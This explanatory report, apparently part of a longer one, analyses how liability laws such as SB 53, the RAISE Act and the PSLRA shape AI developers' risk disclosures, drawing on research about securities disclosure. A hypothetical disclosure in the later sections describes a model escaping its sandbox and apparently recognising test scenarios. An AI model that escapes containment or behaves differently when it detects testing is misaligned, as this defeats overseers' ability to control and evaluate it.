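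OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had worked openly to understand and address the incidents. No court has decided the case yet. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI, some under consumer protection laws, but those cases concern harm to individual ChatGPT users.

### Could federal law override the state bans?

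Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress can override it. A federal law could override SB 53 and RAISE but include its own ban on false statements, perhaps with higher penalties. If it included no such ban, state attorneys general would have to rely on general consumer law, provided Congress hadn't preempted that too. As of early December 2026, the question of federal preemption was unsettled.

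Agencies in California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own reporting rules if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Curi reports that in October the Trump administration announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. Even if the states accepted such reports, their bans on false statements would still apply. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a federal crime, but that law doesn't cover what a company tells the public.

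Companies can also challenge state laws in court. Pao and colleagues report that xAI tried to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and xAI appealed.

### SB 53, RAISE and the PSLRA compared

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | PSLRA safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Frontier developers, private or listed; only large ones face the penalty | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that report to the SEC, and people who speak for them |
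| Statements | Facts, opinions and predictions about catastrophic risk and its management | The same | Forward-looking statements, with exclusions such as IPOs |
| State of mind needed for liability | Lack of good faith, or an unreasonable statement | The same | Actual knowledge, if no other route protects the company |
| Role of warnings | No automatic protection; may make a statement less misleading or more reasonable | The same | Meaningful warnings can protect even a knowingly false prediction in some courts |
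| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | Private investors; the SEC can sue without facing the safe harbor |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Damages for investors' losses if the safe harbor fails |

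## Does fear of liability make companies say less?

A company can avoid publishing false statements by checking its claims more carefully or by publishing less. Lawyers call it a **chilling effect** when fear of liability leads people to withhold honest statements. Congress passed the PSLRA partly to reduce this effect, and some critics of SB 53 worry that California has created a new one. But liability can also make companies say more, because shareholders who lose money often complain that the company didn't warn them.

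Most of the evidence concerns earnings forecasts, which companies publish voluntarily and which researchers can easily count and compare with results.

### Before and after the 1995 safe harbor

Before the PSLRA passed, the accounting researcher Douglas Skinner predicted in *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?* that a stronger safe harbor would lead companies to publish more forecasts. Chief executives surveyed at the time had blamed the threat of lawsuits for their reluctance to publish them.

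*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared forecasts from 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies before and after the PSLRA. After the law, more of them issued sales and earnings forecasts, and the average number per company rose. The increase was larger at companies that had faced a higher risk of being sued, which suggests that the law caused at least part of it. The forecasts didn't become less accurate or more optimistic.

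An earlier version of the study covered 1,178 forecasts by 547 companies in 1994 and 1996, or about one per company a year. According to Stanford Business School (1998), the increase in forecasts came mainly from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news. A year earlier, the SEC had reported that the law had little effect on disclosure. The study's evidence is better than a survey, but every eligible company got the safe harbor at the same time, so none could serve as a comparison. The technology boom may also have given the companies at highest risk of a lawsuit more good news to forecast.

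### What companies do after a lawsuit

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies involved in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After a suit, companies were less likely to hold earnings calls or issue forecasts. Their forecasts covered shorter periods, contained fewer numbers and gave wider ranges. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, so the companies had apparently not become worse at forecasting. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that, despite the PSLRA, lawsuits encourage companies to cut back on statements that someone could later hold against them.

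In *Does litigation change managers’ beliefs*, Billings et al. (2021) found a different pattern when they separated good news from bad. They examined 654 suits over earnings disclosures from 2001 to 2015 and counted the forecasts each company issued in the two years before and after the suit.

| Forecast compared with analysts' expectations | Average per quarter before the suit | After the suit | Change |
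|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0.495 | 0.635 | +28% |
| In line | 0.908 | 0.835 | −8% |
| Better | 0.448 | 0.356 | −21% |

The total hardly changed, but companies issued less good news and more warnings, and they published the warnings earlier. Many companies began issuing forecasts only after the suit.

Part of the increase in warnings could reflect worse news, since the sued companies were less profitable in the following year than similar companies that weren't sued. Billings et al. used those similar companies as a comparison group and controlled for other influences on disclosure, but such adjustments are rarely perfect. They also left out 2,219 suits that weren't about earnings disclosures, a group that would probably have included any suit over a false safety claim.

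### Does a warning help?

Warning investors early about bad news can reduce a company's liability because fewer people buy its shares at an inflated price. In 1994 Skinner found that 25% of companies facing large negative earnings news warned investors in advance, while only 6% of those with large positive news announced it early. He attributed the difference to fear of lawsuits.

Still, 75% of the companies with bad news said nothing. *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk* (Billings and Cedergren, 2015) found almost the same rate, 74%, in the decade after October 2000. Even among companies that had recently issued forecasts, 52% stayed silent.

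One reason executives didn't warn of bad results may be that they wanted to sell their own shares first. The more shares they sold in the two weeks after an earnings announcement, the less likely they were to have warned of bad results in the next quarter. Silence and selling each increased the risk of a lawsuit, and the two together increased it further. A warning gave some protection even if executives had sold shares.

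Pure silence isn't fraud under Rule 10b-5, but investors can usually find an earlier optimistic statement that the company left uncorrected. In the sample that Billings et al. studied, 43% of the suits alleged that the company had failed to warn at all, and the other 57% alleged that it had warned too little or too late.

Companies also have some reason to fear saying too much. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) describes research in which companies that disclosed more through press releases and conference calls were more likely to do badly in class actions. Investors can quote each extra statement in a lawsuit, whereas a warning makes later bad news less of a surprise. The pattern may also arise because companies in deeper trouble talk more.

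### When the risk of a lawsuit changes

It is hard to isolate how the risk of a lawsuit affects companies' forecasts, because forecasts can also affect that risk. Some researchers therefore look for legal changes that affected one group of companies but not another.

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit made it harder for investors to plead scienter, and class actions then fell by 50% more there than in other circuits. Joel Houston and three colleagues matched 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit with 467 similar companies elsewhere. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) reports that companies in the circuit became about 6% less likely to issue any earnings forecast in a given year. The two groups had issued about the same number of forecasts before the ruling, but three years after it, companies in the circuit averaged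 2.5 a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere.

The effect reversed after 2007, when the U.S. Supreme Court in *Tellabs* set a single national test for pleading scienter. Ninth Circuit companies then became more likely to issue forecasts. Houston and his colleagues also found that companies in Nevada issued fewer forecasts after a 2001 state law reduced their risk of being sued.

In 2010, in a case about National Australia Bank, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in American courts. The ruling made lawsuits less costly for foreign companies whose shares also trade in the US, without changing what counts as fraud. Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019), in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that these companies' voluntary disclosure of both good and bad news then fell.

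All of these results suggest that the threat of lawsuits makes companies say more. But *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that the threat of derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, makes companies say less. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission before every such suit. Boards usually refuse, because most of their members are defendants. An earlier study estimated that these laws cut derivative suits by a third.

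Companies in those states then disclosed more. The frequency of earnings forecasts rose 12% on the study's logarithmic scale, or about 29% more forecasts for an average company. Management's discussion of results in annual reports became 7% longer. Companies published more good news and more bad news, and their forecasts became more precise.

The increase was concentrated in industries with unpredictable sales or profits, where an honest forecast is most likely to look false later. This is good evidence of a chilling effect, and AI developers also face a lot of uncertainty. But shareholders may also have demanded more information because they could no longer sue as easily. The estimate for forecasts relies on only the last five states to change their laws.

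### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is that investors sue companies both over false statements and over missing warnings. Fear of being sued over a false statement discourages optimistic forecasts, while fear of being sued over a missing warning encourages companies to warn early. A researcher who counts all forecasts together can therefore miss both effects.

This can't explain everything, because Naughton and colleagues found that companies disclosed less good and bad news when suits became less costly, while Bourveau and colleagues found that they disclosed more of both. The type of suit may matter. Managers may fear a derivative suit more than a class action that their company's insurer will settle, because a derivative suit targets them directly and insurance doesn't cover their dishonesty.

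In *Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation*, Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023) offer another explanation, which depends on how bad the news is. Suppose investors would pay $46 for a share of Calder AI if it published no safety results, because they would suspect it was hiding bad ones. If the actual results would put the price at $47, Calder gains by publishing them. But if shareholders can sue over hidden bad results, and buyers expect to recover an average of $2 a share that way, they will pay $48 while Calder stays silent, so it gains by not publishing.

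If the results would put the share price at $30, hiding them could cost investors enough for a lawyer to take their case. The chief executive might then lose her job, so she publishes the results. But if they would put the price at $5, she may hide them, because the benefit of a high share price outweighs the later penalty. In this model, making lawsuits harder leads companies to reveal more of the mildly bad news and less of the very bad news. The overall effect depends on how likely companies were to be sued before the change.

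The model assumes that bad news eventually comes out. This is reasonable for earnings, because a company that hides a bad quarter has to report it within months. But if Calder hides evidence of a 2% chance of a catastrophe, an incident or leak may never reveal it. Fear of a lawsuit over silence is therefore a weaker reason to disclose AI risks than to disclose poor sales. If Calder publishes an estimate, however, anyone can criticize it. The chilling effect could be stronger for AI risk than the research on earnings suggests, though nobody has shown this.

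Environmental disclosures may be a closer comparison. Robinson, Skinner and Wang studied how companies weigh the risk of omitting such information against the risk of misstating it. In their summary on LexBlog, they write that companies seem to think disclosing past emissions carries a relatively high risk of litigation, while disclosing environmental risks and emissions targets carries a relatively low one. If AI developers think the same way, they will be more reluctant to publish test results and incident counts than general warnings and plans.

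### The Year 2000 act

Congress wrote a safe harbor in the 1990s to get companies to share information about a technological danger. Many computers couldn't recognize dates after 1999 and might have treated 2000 as 1900. A bank or hospital needed to know whether its suppliers' systems would keep working, but industry groups told senators that companies were reluctant to share what they knew because they feared lawsuits if it proved inaccurate.

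Congress found in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) that concern about liability was "impeding the disclosure and exchange" of information. According to Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*, the White House sent Congress a bill on July 27, 1998, and President Clinton signed the final version less than three months later.

The act covered estimates, plans, test results and known problems, whether or not the company was listed. A person who sued over a false statement had to prove that it was material and that the speaker had known it was false, intended to mislead, or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Carelessness alone was not enough. The proof also had to be "clear and convincing," a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

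Companies got further protection if they put a statement in writing and labeled it a "year 2000 readiness disclosure." People suing the company generally couldn't use such a document as evidence that its contents were true. If a software maker disclosed that its payroll program would fail in January and a customer later sued over the failure, the customer would have to prove the defect another way. Judges could limit this protection if the company had acted in bad faith.

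This second protection is unusual because it applies to accurate bad news. The PSLRA's safe harbor offers no such protection, and California was able to cite OpenAI's own warnings in its suit over the Hugging Face attack.

Federal agencies could also ask companies for information under a promise of confidentiality. Nobody could use a company's answers against it in a civil suit without its consent, unless they obtained the same information separately. Competitors could cooperate on solving the problem without violating antitrust law, as long as they didn't fix prices or organize boycotts.

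Congress limited these protections. They didn't apply to regulators enforcing the law, and in securities suits they didn't cover statements in SEC filings or offers to sell shares. Consumers could still sue over false advertising, and a company could still be liable for selling a defective product even if its statements about the product were protected. FindLaw's *Year 2000* pointed out that the act didn't require anyone to disclose anything.

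It is unclear how much the 1998 act increased disclosure, because it applied to the whole country at once and companies would have had more to report as the deadline approached anyway. In 1999 Congress passed the Y2K Act, which limited lawsuits over the failures themselves. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §6601* summarizes Congress's finding that fear of lawsuits was still keeping experts from fixing the problem. That finding was more about repairs than disclosure, but it suggests that companies still feared being sued after the 1998 act.

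### Does SB 53 make silence safer?

After Governor Newsom signed SB 53, people debated online whether its ban on false statements would discourage AI developers from discussing catastrophic risk. One critic argued that silence is the safest course because a company that says nothing can't say anything false. The critic thought the pressure to stay silent would be strongest when a developer's honest view contradicted prevailing opinion, and gave COVID-19 as an example.

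A defender of SB 53 replied that the law also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject completely. The critic answered that the incentive to stay silent would remain wherever publication is voluntary, such as in podcasts and blog posts. The defender accepted that the incentive existed, but thought a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods would do more good than harm if developers had to publish enough detail.

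Both sides have a point, because mandatory publication sets a minimum but a cautious lawyer can still cut anything beyond it. For example, Calder's chief executive doesn't have to give her own estimate of the risk in an interview. If she puts it at 10% while her team says 1%, the public might learn more from the interview than from the company's published summary.

SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce the chilling effect. It may not help much with an unpopular estimate, though, since a court might judge reasonableness by prevailing expert opinion.

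The law doesn't seem to have stopped Anthropic from speaking publicly about AI risk. The company published its long risk report in August 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, and a month later its chief executive publicly warned about AI agents seizing control of the internet. But one outspoken company is weak evidence about the others, and nobody outside Anthropic can see what it decided not to publish.

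### What might a statement cost?

Suppose Calder, now listed, is deciding whether to publish a reassuring risk estimate. It expects a 2% chance of an incident that leads to a lawsuit, and a 30% chance that a court would then hold it liable. If the investors' claim is worth $10 billion, the expected cost is

*0.02 × 0.30 × $10 billion = $60 million*

With the same probabilities, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of only $6,000. If Calder stayed silent, fear of investors would therefore explain it much better than fear of SB 53. But these figures are invented, and the comparison changes a lot under other assumptions.

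| Assumption | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Investors recover the full $10 billion | $60 million |
| Investors recover only the $150 million they overpaid | $900,000 |
| California seeks $1 million, but only after an incident | $6,000 |
| California has a 30% chance of winning $1 million, with or without an incident | $300,000 |

The second row follows the reasoning in the BP case. If Calder told investors that the chance of an incident was 0.5% when it was 2%, they overpaid by 1.5% of the $10 billion they would lose in an incident. The last row reflects that California's attorney general doesn't have to wait for a disaster.

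The calculation also leaves out the expected cost of silence. Suppose that if Calder says nothing about the risk, there is still a 10% chance that a court holds it liable after an incident, because investors find some other misleading statement. Silence then has an expected cost of $20 million, and the reassuring estimate adds $40 million to that. If a candid warning would cut the chance of liability to 5%, it would save Calder an expected $10 million compared with silence. Fear of liability would then discourage the reassurance and encourage the warning, much as Billings et al. found with earnings forecasts.

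A 30% chance of liability is also probably too high an estimate for an honest company that did careful work, and a chilling effect is about honest speech. If the chance is 3%, the expected cost of the $10 billion claim falls to $6 million. Calder would have to add its legal fees and the risk of other government suits, then weigh the total against what it gains from speaking, such as customers' trust.

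The people who decide what to publish rarely pay these costs themselves. Schantl and Wagenhofer cite a study of class action settlements from 2006 to 2012, which found that individual officers and directors paid nothing in 98% of cases. But a lawsuit can damage an executive's reputation and take up much of her time. In the sample studied by Billings et al., even dismissed suits lasted almost two years on average.

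## Do safe harbors produce vague and hedged language?

A statement can be hedged without being vague. "We think there is a 1% to 5% chance of a serious incident this year" expresses uncertainty, but investors can still compare it with the company's internal estimates. "Serious incidents could occur" is true at any probability above zero, so investors learn almost nothing from it. Critics of safe harbors suspect that the law encourages companies to write vague sentences instead of specific ones.

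Suppose Calder AI's lawyer is considering adding a warning to the annual report that an earthquake could damage its data centers. The sentence is true and takes her five minutes to write. If an earthquake does strike, Calder can point to the warning when investors complain that they weren't told. Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, called risk factors "like a free insurance policy" in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). Warnings do carry some legal risk, because investors have sometimes sued over their wording, as they did with Facebook. But a New York judge observed in 2024 that decisions allowing such claims are "relatively uncommon," according to Katten.

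A precise claim about safety carries more legal risk, because a single test report can prove it wrong.

The PSLRA protects vague predictions as immaterial, but a company that makes a specific prediction and relies on its warnings needs those warnings to be specific too. In principle, the safe harbor should therefore encourage better warnings, but whether it does depends on how strictly judges apply it and on what lawyers tell their clients.

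### What lawyers advise

Pao and colleagues advise AI companies to be careful with technical terms until the industry agrees on what they mean. For public statements, they call plain wording without technical terms "the safer course," because a court is less likely to compare it with a definition in a law or an industry standard. Investors would usually prefer a statement they can test, but Pao and colleagues point out that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, and that a word like "every" can turn a general message into a "testable statement."

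This is reasonable advice for a company that uses a term loosely. If Calder's safeguards don't meet the published definition of a security level, Calder shouldn't claim that level. But a company whose safeguards do meet the definition also reduces its legal risk by calling them "strong" instead, and then the public learns less.

Lawyers have some reason for caution. Pao and colleagues cite Cornerstone Research's count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

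Their advice about claims differs from lawyers' advice about warnings, which Katten says should be specific and current. A company that follows both will describe its risks precisely and its safety work vaguely. For example, Calder might tell investors that two customers provide 40% of its revenue, but describe its safety work only by saying that it "takes safety seriously."

The safe harbor isn't the main reason for vague claims about safety work. Most of those claims concern the present, which the safe harbor doesn't cover, so companies make them vague to avoid ordinary liability. Repealing the safe harbor wouldn't remove that incentive, and it could make companies vaguer about the future as well.

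### Do companies that fear lawsuits write worse warnings?

Before 2005, when the SEC began requiring risk factors in annual reports, companies could choose whether to include warnings in those reports to gain the PSLRA's protection. If fear of lawsuits leads to boilerplate, the companies that investors were most likely to sue should have written the worst warnings.

Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at higher risk of a lawsuit published more cautionary language, changed it more from year to year, and made it easier to read. This is the opposite of what we would expect if safe harbors produced vague language. The yearly changes matter legally. In the American Express and Baxter cases, courts criticized both companies for repeating the same warnings while their risks grew.

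*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard 2016) found that the difference shrank after the SEC made risk factors mandatory. An earlier version (Nelson and Pritchard 2014) also tested whether the warnings helped investors judge how risky a company was. Warnings from companies at high risk of a lawsuit were significantly more informative while disclosure was voluntary, but not once it was mandatory.

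These results are evidence against the simple claim that the safe harbor produces boilerplate. Under the safe harbor without a disclosure mandate, the companies most at risk of being sued wrote better warnings. But Nelson and Pritchard also concluded that for some companies voluntary disclosure was no substitute for a mandate, and a company that doesn't expect a lawsuit has little legal reason to warn anyone. Their measures of quality are also indirect. Calder could rewrite its warnings every year in clear English without revealing whether it thinks a disaster has a 1% or a 20% chance.

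Mandatory warnings may have had the useful side effect of encouraging companies to make predictions. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared companies that had published risk factors voluntarily before 2005 with companies that began only when they had to. HKUST (2022) reports that the late starters then issued more forward-looking statements, apparently because their managers saw less legal risk in making them. Congress had hoped for a similar result in 1995, that companies would warn investors and then feel free to make predictions. However, the finding concerns the number of predictions, and a vague one such as "we expect continued growth" tells investors little they don't already know.

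The best evidence that the safe harbor affects the lawsuit risk of optimistic language comes from *When are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?* (Cazier, Merkley and Treu, 2020). Earlier research had found that companies with a more positive tone in their written disclosures were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits. Cazier and colleagues separated statements about the future from other statements, and found that a positive tone was significantly less related to later lawsuits in statements about the future than in the others.

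A company that wants to sound safe therefore has a reason to talk about the future. "We expect to lead the industry in safety" carries less legal risk than "we lead the industry in safety." The safe harbor may not fully explain this difference, because investors would find it harder to prove a prediction false even without one. Optimistic statements can also be specific rather than vague, such as "we expect revenue to double."

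Investors seem to benefit when companies are specific about their risks. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often risk factors mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts. The stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks.

### Boilerplate about AI

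*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for mentions of AI. The share of companies that listed AI among their risks rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. In the 2024 reports, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. That is what one would expect if companies had almost no reason to leave a warning out. But many of these warnings may be sincere, since criminals can use AI to attack a bank that doesn't use AI itself.

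The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from a sample of 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common subjects. Companies of all types relied on broad boilerplate. Meta, for example, warned that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products." The largest technology companies often attributed societal risks to misuse by other people and rarely acknowledged their own role. A few companies were more informative. An infrastructure fund run by Blackstone, for example, admitted that neither it nor the companies it invests in could "fully validate" how AI systems turn inputs into outputs.

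No company in the sample, which included Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities. Fear of liability might explain some of these omissions, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest. But companies only have to report risks that are material to their own business or investors. And Anthropic warned investors about existential risk in 2026 despite the stricter liability that applies to an IPO.

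The study has no systematic measure of boilerplate, so it can't show what share of AI warnings are empty. It also can't isolate the effect of the safe harbor, because it has no comparison group of similar companies not covered by it. Similarly, companies wrote more about their cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of those disclosures improved.

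### The SEC's plan to shorten risk factors

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in Dallas in February 2026 that risk factors have become "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" (speech reprinted as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). As a commissioner in 2005, he supported the rule that extended risk factors to annual and quarterly reports. He and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night."

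By 2024, S&P 500 companies devoted an average of nearly 14 pages to risk factors, up from just over 12 in 2020, according to figures from Deloitte and the University of Southern California that Bloomberg Government cites. The SEC had tried to reverse the trend in 2020 by requiring a summary whenever the section exceeds 15 pages. Some companies may have cut their risk factors to avoid writing a summary. But a summary costs far less than losing a defense in court, and Atkins said many more companies kept the long version and put a summary on top.

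Atkins suggested that the SEC or companies could maintain a standard list of risks that affect most businesses, such as wars and natural disasters, and publish it outside the annual report. Each company would refer to the list and write only about its own particular risks. As an alternative, Atkins suggested that the SEC could create a new safe harbor for omissions, so that a company wouldn't be liable for failing to disclose the effects of publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies.

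The new safe harbor might not shorten risk factors much. Calder's earthquake warning helps the company answer investors who complain that it left out the risk, and it also serves as cautionary language for the revenue forecast. Atkins's safe harbor would make the warning unnecessary only for the first purpose, so a careful lawyer would keep it. In *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling*, Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault (2026), lawyers who represent investors, raise a similar objection to the standard list. They think companies may keep their long lists of warnings for fear of losing a defense against fraud claims.

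The wording would matter a great deal for AI developers. A grocery chain could reasonably omit a warning that AI might disrupt the economy. But a disaster caused by Calder's own model would also be a publicized event that affected most companies, so Atkins's safe harbor, read literally, might protect Calder even if it had never mentioned the possibility. The SEC could prevent this with an exception for events that the company helps to cause. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) also predicts that courts will struggle with what is "reasonably likely" to affect most companies.

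Business groups mostly welcomed more protection. Bloomberg Government reports that the US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor for events that affect most companies. Nasdaq wanted the SEC to specify that risk factors are only about the future, which would make it harder for investors to argue that saying a risk "could" occur implies it hasn't occurred yet. The law firm Jones Day proposed treating a company's choice of which risks to disclose as an opinion. Investors could then win only by proving that management didn't believe its statements or had omitted facts. Under that rule, Calder could leave out catastrophic risk and defend the omission as its sincere judgment.

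Investors were more skeptical. The New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability." The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund argued that when a risk is common to many companies, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do about it. CalPERS agreed that boilerplate doesn't help investors, but opposed replacing companies' own disclosures with a standard list. Ormsbee and colleagues pointed to Facebook, which paid the SEC $100 million over its warnings about misuse of data. They asked whether a company in that position could claim under the new rules that data breaches are a risk everyone shares.

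Fear of lawsuits may not be the only cause of boilerplate. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* in July, Atkins complained that some companies keep old disclosures or copy competitors' disclosures without considering whether they are material. He told an audience of corporate governance professionals that "the buck stops with you." If much of the boilerplate comes from copying, a new safe harbor will do little to reduce it.

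As of early December 2026, neither idea seems to have become a formal proposal. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) gave October as the target for a broader proposal on companies' disclosures. In November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the rules on executive pay, which are only one part of the regulation under review. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on November 23, reports that the agency had not yet proposed meaningful litigation reform. A&O Shearman also doubts that the reforms will outlast the current administration.

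### "Low" risk in AI safety reports

AI developers also use imprecise language in their safety reports, which they write partly for researchers and governments. No one seems to have published a count of how often they rate a risk with a word such as "low" without giving a number. Anthropic is a useful example because it publishes so much. It gives exact figures for many test results but mostly describes the overall danger in words, even though the formula in its August report could produce a number.

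OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It classifies dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical," but these levels describe only what a model could help someone do, not how likely anyone is to do it.

Words for probabilities are ambiguous unless someone defines them. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 10% or less, while US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Even a defined word can be too broad for catastrophes. A 5% chance and a 0.01% chance are both "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale, but for a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 50,000 and 100 respectively.

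Liability may not explain why developers prefer to rate risk in words. The PSLRA's safe harbor can't have protected Anthropic's earlier risk ratings, because the company wasn't yet reporting to the SEC. Other kinds of liability could have had an effect, but Anthropic was already rating risk in words in its 2025 pilot report, when it was private and California's SB 53 had not taken effect. Its August 2026 report used similar language, although by then the law was in force and the company was preparing to list. Anthropic may have been planning for a listing all along, but greater legal exposure doesn't seem to have changed its style much.

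Genuine uncertainty is a better explanation for vague language. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a figure such as 0.3% is a guess that can look like a measurement. If Calder's assessors disagree by a factor of a hundred, "low" may seem more honest than a single number.

But a company can publish a range even when it is uncertain. Calder could write that its assessors' estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, which would convey the size of the risk and how little they know about it. METR published a range with its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although it had data to work from. A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk would rely much more on judgment, and the developer could say so.

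Bad publicity is probably another reason for vague language. Newspapers would report "Calder admits 1% chance of catastrophe" even if nobody could sue over the estimate, and customers and regulators would react. Calder's marketing staff would therefore prefer to call the risk "low" even if its lawyers didn't advise it.

Internal documents could help separate these explanations. If a company's assessors use numbers with each other and the company replaces those numbers with words before publication, uncertainty isn't the main reason for the vague language. It will also help to see whether Anthropic's safety reports become less specific now that it is listed, especially if OpenAI stays private for a while and its reports don't change. Two companies wouldn't prove much, but there are few others to compare.

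### A vague warning, rewritten

Suppose Calder is considering this sentence for its annual report:

> Our models could behave unexpectedly. We believe the risk of serious harm is low, but our testing may not identify every problem.

An investor could challenge it by showing that Calder didn't believe the risk was low, had no sound basis for thinking so, or already knew of a serious problem. Without internal documents, that would be difficult. A more specific version might read:

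> In our March tests, Calder 4 left its sandbox in 31 of 1,000 scenarios. It appeared to recognize 430 of the scenarios as tests. We did not test it without our usual filters. Our seven assessors put the chance that it will contribute to an incident killing more than 50 people within two years at between 0.5% and 10%, with a median of 1%. After such an incident, we would expect regulators to take the model, which provides 60% of our revenue, off the market.

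| What Calder now claims | What could show that the claim is false | Could the PSLRA's safe harbor protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model left its sandbox in 31 of 1,000 scenarios | Test logs | No |
| It appeared to recognize 430 scenarios as tests | Transcripts and the scoring method | No |
| Calder ran no tests without filters | Test records | No |
| The assessors' estimates had this range and median | Their written estimates | No |
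| The chance of an incident is about 1% | No single outcome, though a long record of similar estimates could count against it | Perhaps |
| Regulators would take the model off the market | Their response to an incident | Probably |
| The model provides 60% of revenue | The company's accounts | No |

Most of the claims became testable immediately, but the probability of a catastrophe didn't. Investors don't have to wait for a disaster, though, to check whether Calder reported its assessors' views accurately. If their median estimate was really 4%, Calder has misstated a fact.

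Calder's lawyer could object that the specific version contains more claims that might be wrong. In an IPO registration statement, the company could be liable for an innocent counting error if it was material. Calder might also have a good reason to remove the sentence about filters, since it might help attackers. But once the IPO exclusion no longer applies, the specific version gives Calder better cautionary language for its revenue forecast, and investors could hardly accuse the company of presenting the sandbox problem as hypothetical. If the figures are right, the specific version might be the safer one to publish.

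## How could the law punish dishonest risk estimates but not honest mistakes?

Suppose Calder AI tells investors there is a 1% chance each year that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, and a critic thinks the chance is 5%. A year passes without a catastrophe. That was 99% likely if Calder is right and 95% likely if the critic is right, so the quiet year favors Calder's estimate by a factor of only

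*0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04*

Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely at the start of the year should now favor Calder's by about 51 to 49. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same factor, so it would take about 73 years to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the dispute were between 0.1% and 1%, it would take about 331 years. Calder will have replaced its models many times by then, so the later years would provide little evidence about the model it originally rated.

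A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely under the critic's estimate. But it still wouldn't show whether Calder had lied or made an honest mistake. To judge that, a court or regulator has to look at what the company knew and how it arrived at the figure.

### Scoring many smaller forecasts

Weather forecasters are easier to test because they make predictions every day. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed grading them by squaring the difference between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average of these squares is the Brier score, and a lower score is better.

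Calder could forecast events that are much more common than catastrophes, such as whether outside testers will get past a particular filter within a month. Suppose it makes 100 of these forecasts, its staff think the chance is 30% each time, and 30 of the events happen.

| What Calder publishes | Score for each of the 30 events that happened | Score for each of the 70 that didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
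| 30%, its real estimate | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 10%, to look safer | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Calder gets a better score by publishing its real estimate. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but publishes *q* should expect her score to be worse by (*p* − *q*)² than if she had published *p*.

The SEC's *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013) already lets companies publish a similar check on their estimates of financial risk. A company can report its "value at risk," a loss it expects to exceed only rarely, and then report how often its actual losses exceeded that amount. Suppose a bank expects to lose more than $10 million on 5% of trading days, about 12 or 13 days a year. If it loses more than that on 40 days, investors have good reason to distrust its model.

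Scoring doesn't work nearly as well for the catastrophe estimate itself. If Calder believes the annual chance is 5% but publishes 1%, its expected score worsens by only 0.0016. In any year without a catastrophe, the false estimate scores better than the honest one would have (0.0001 against 0.0025).

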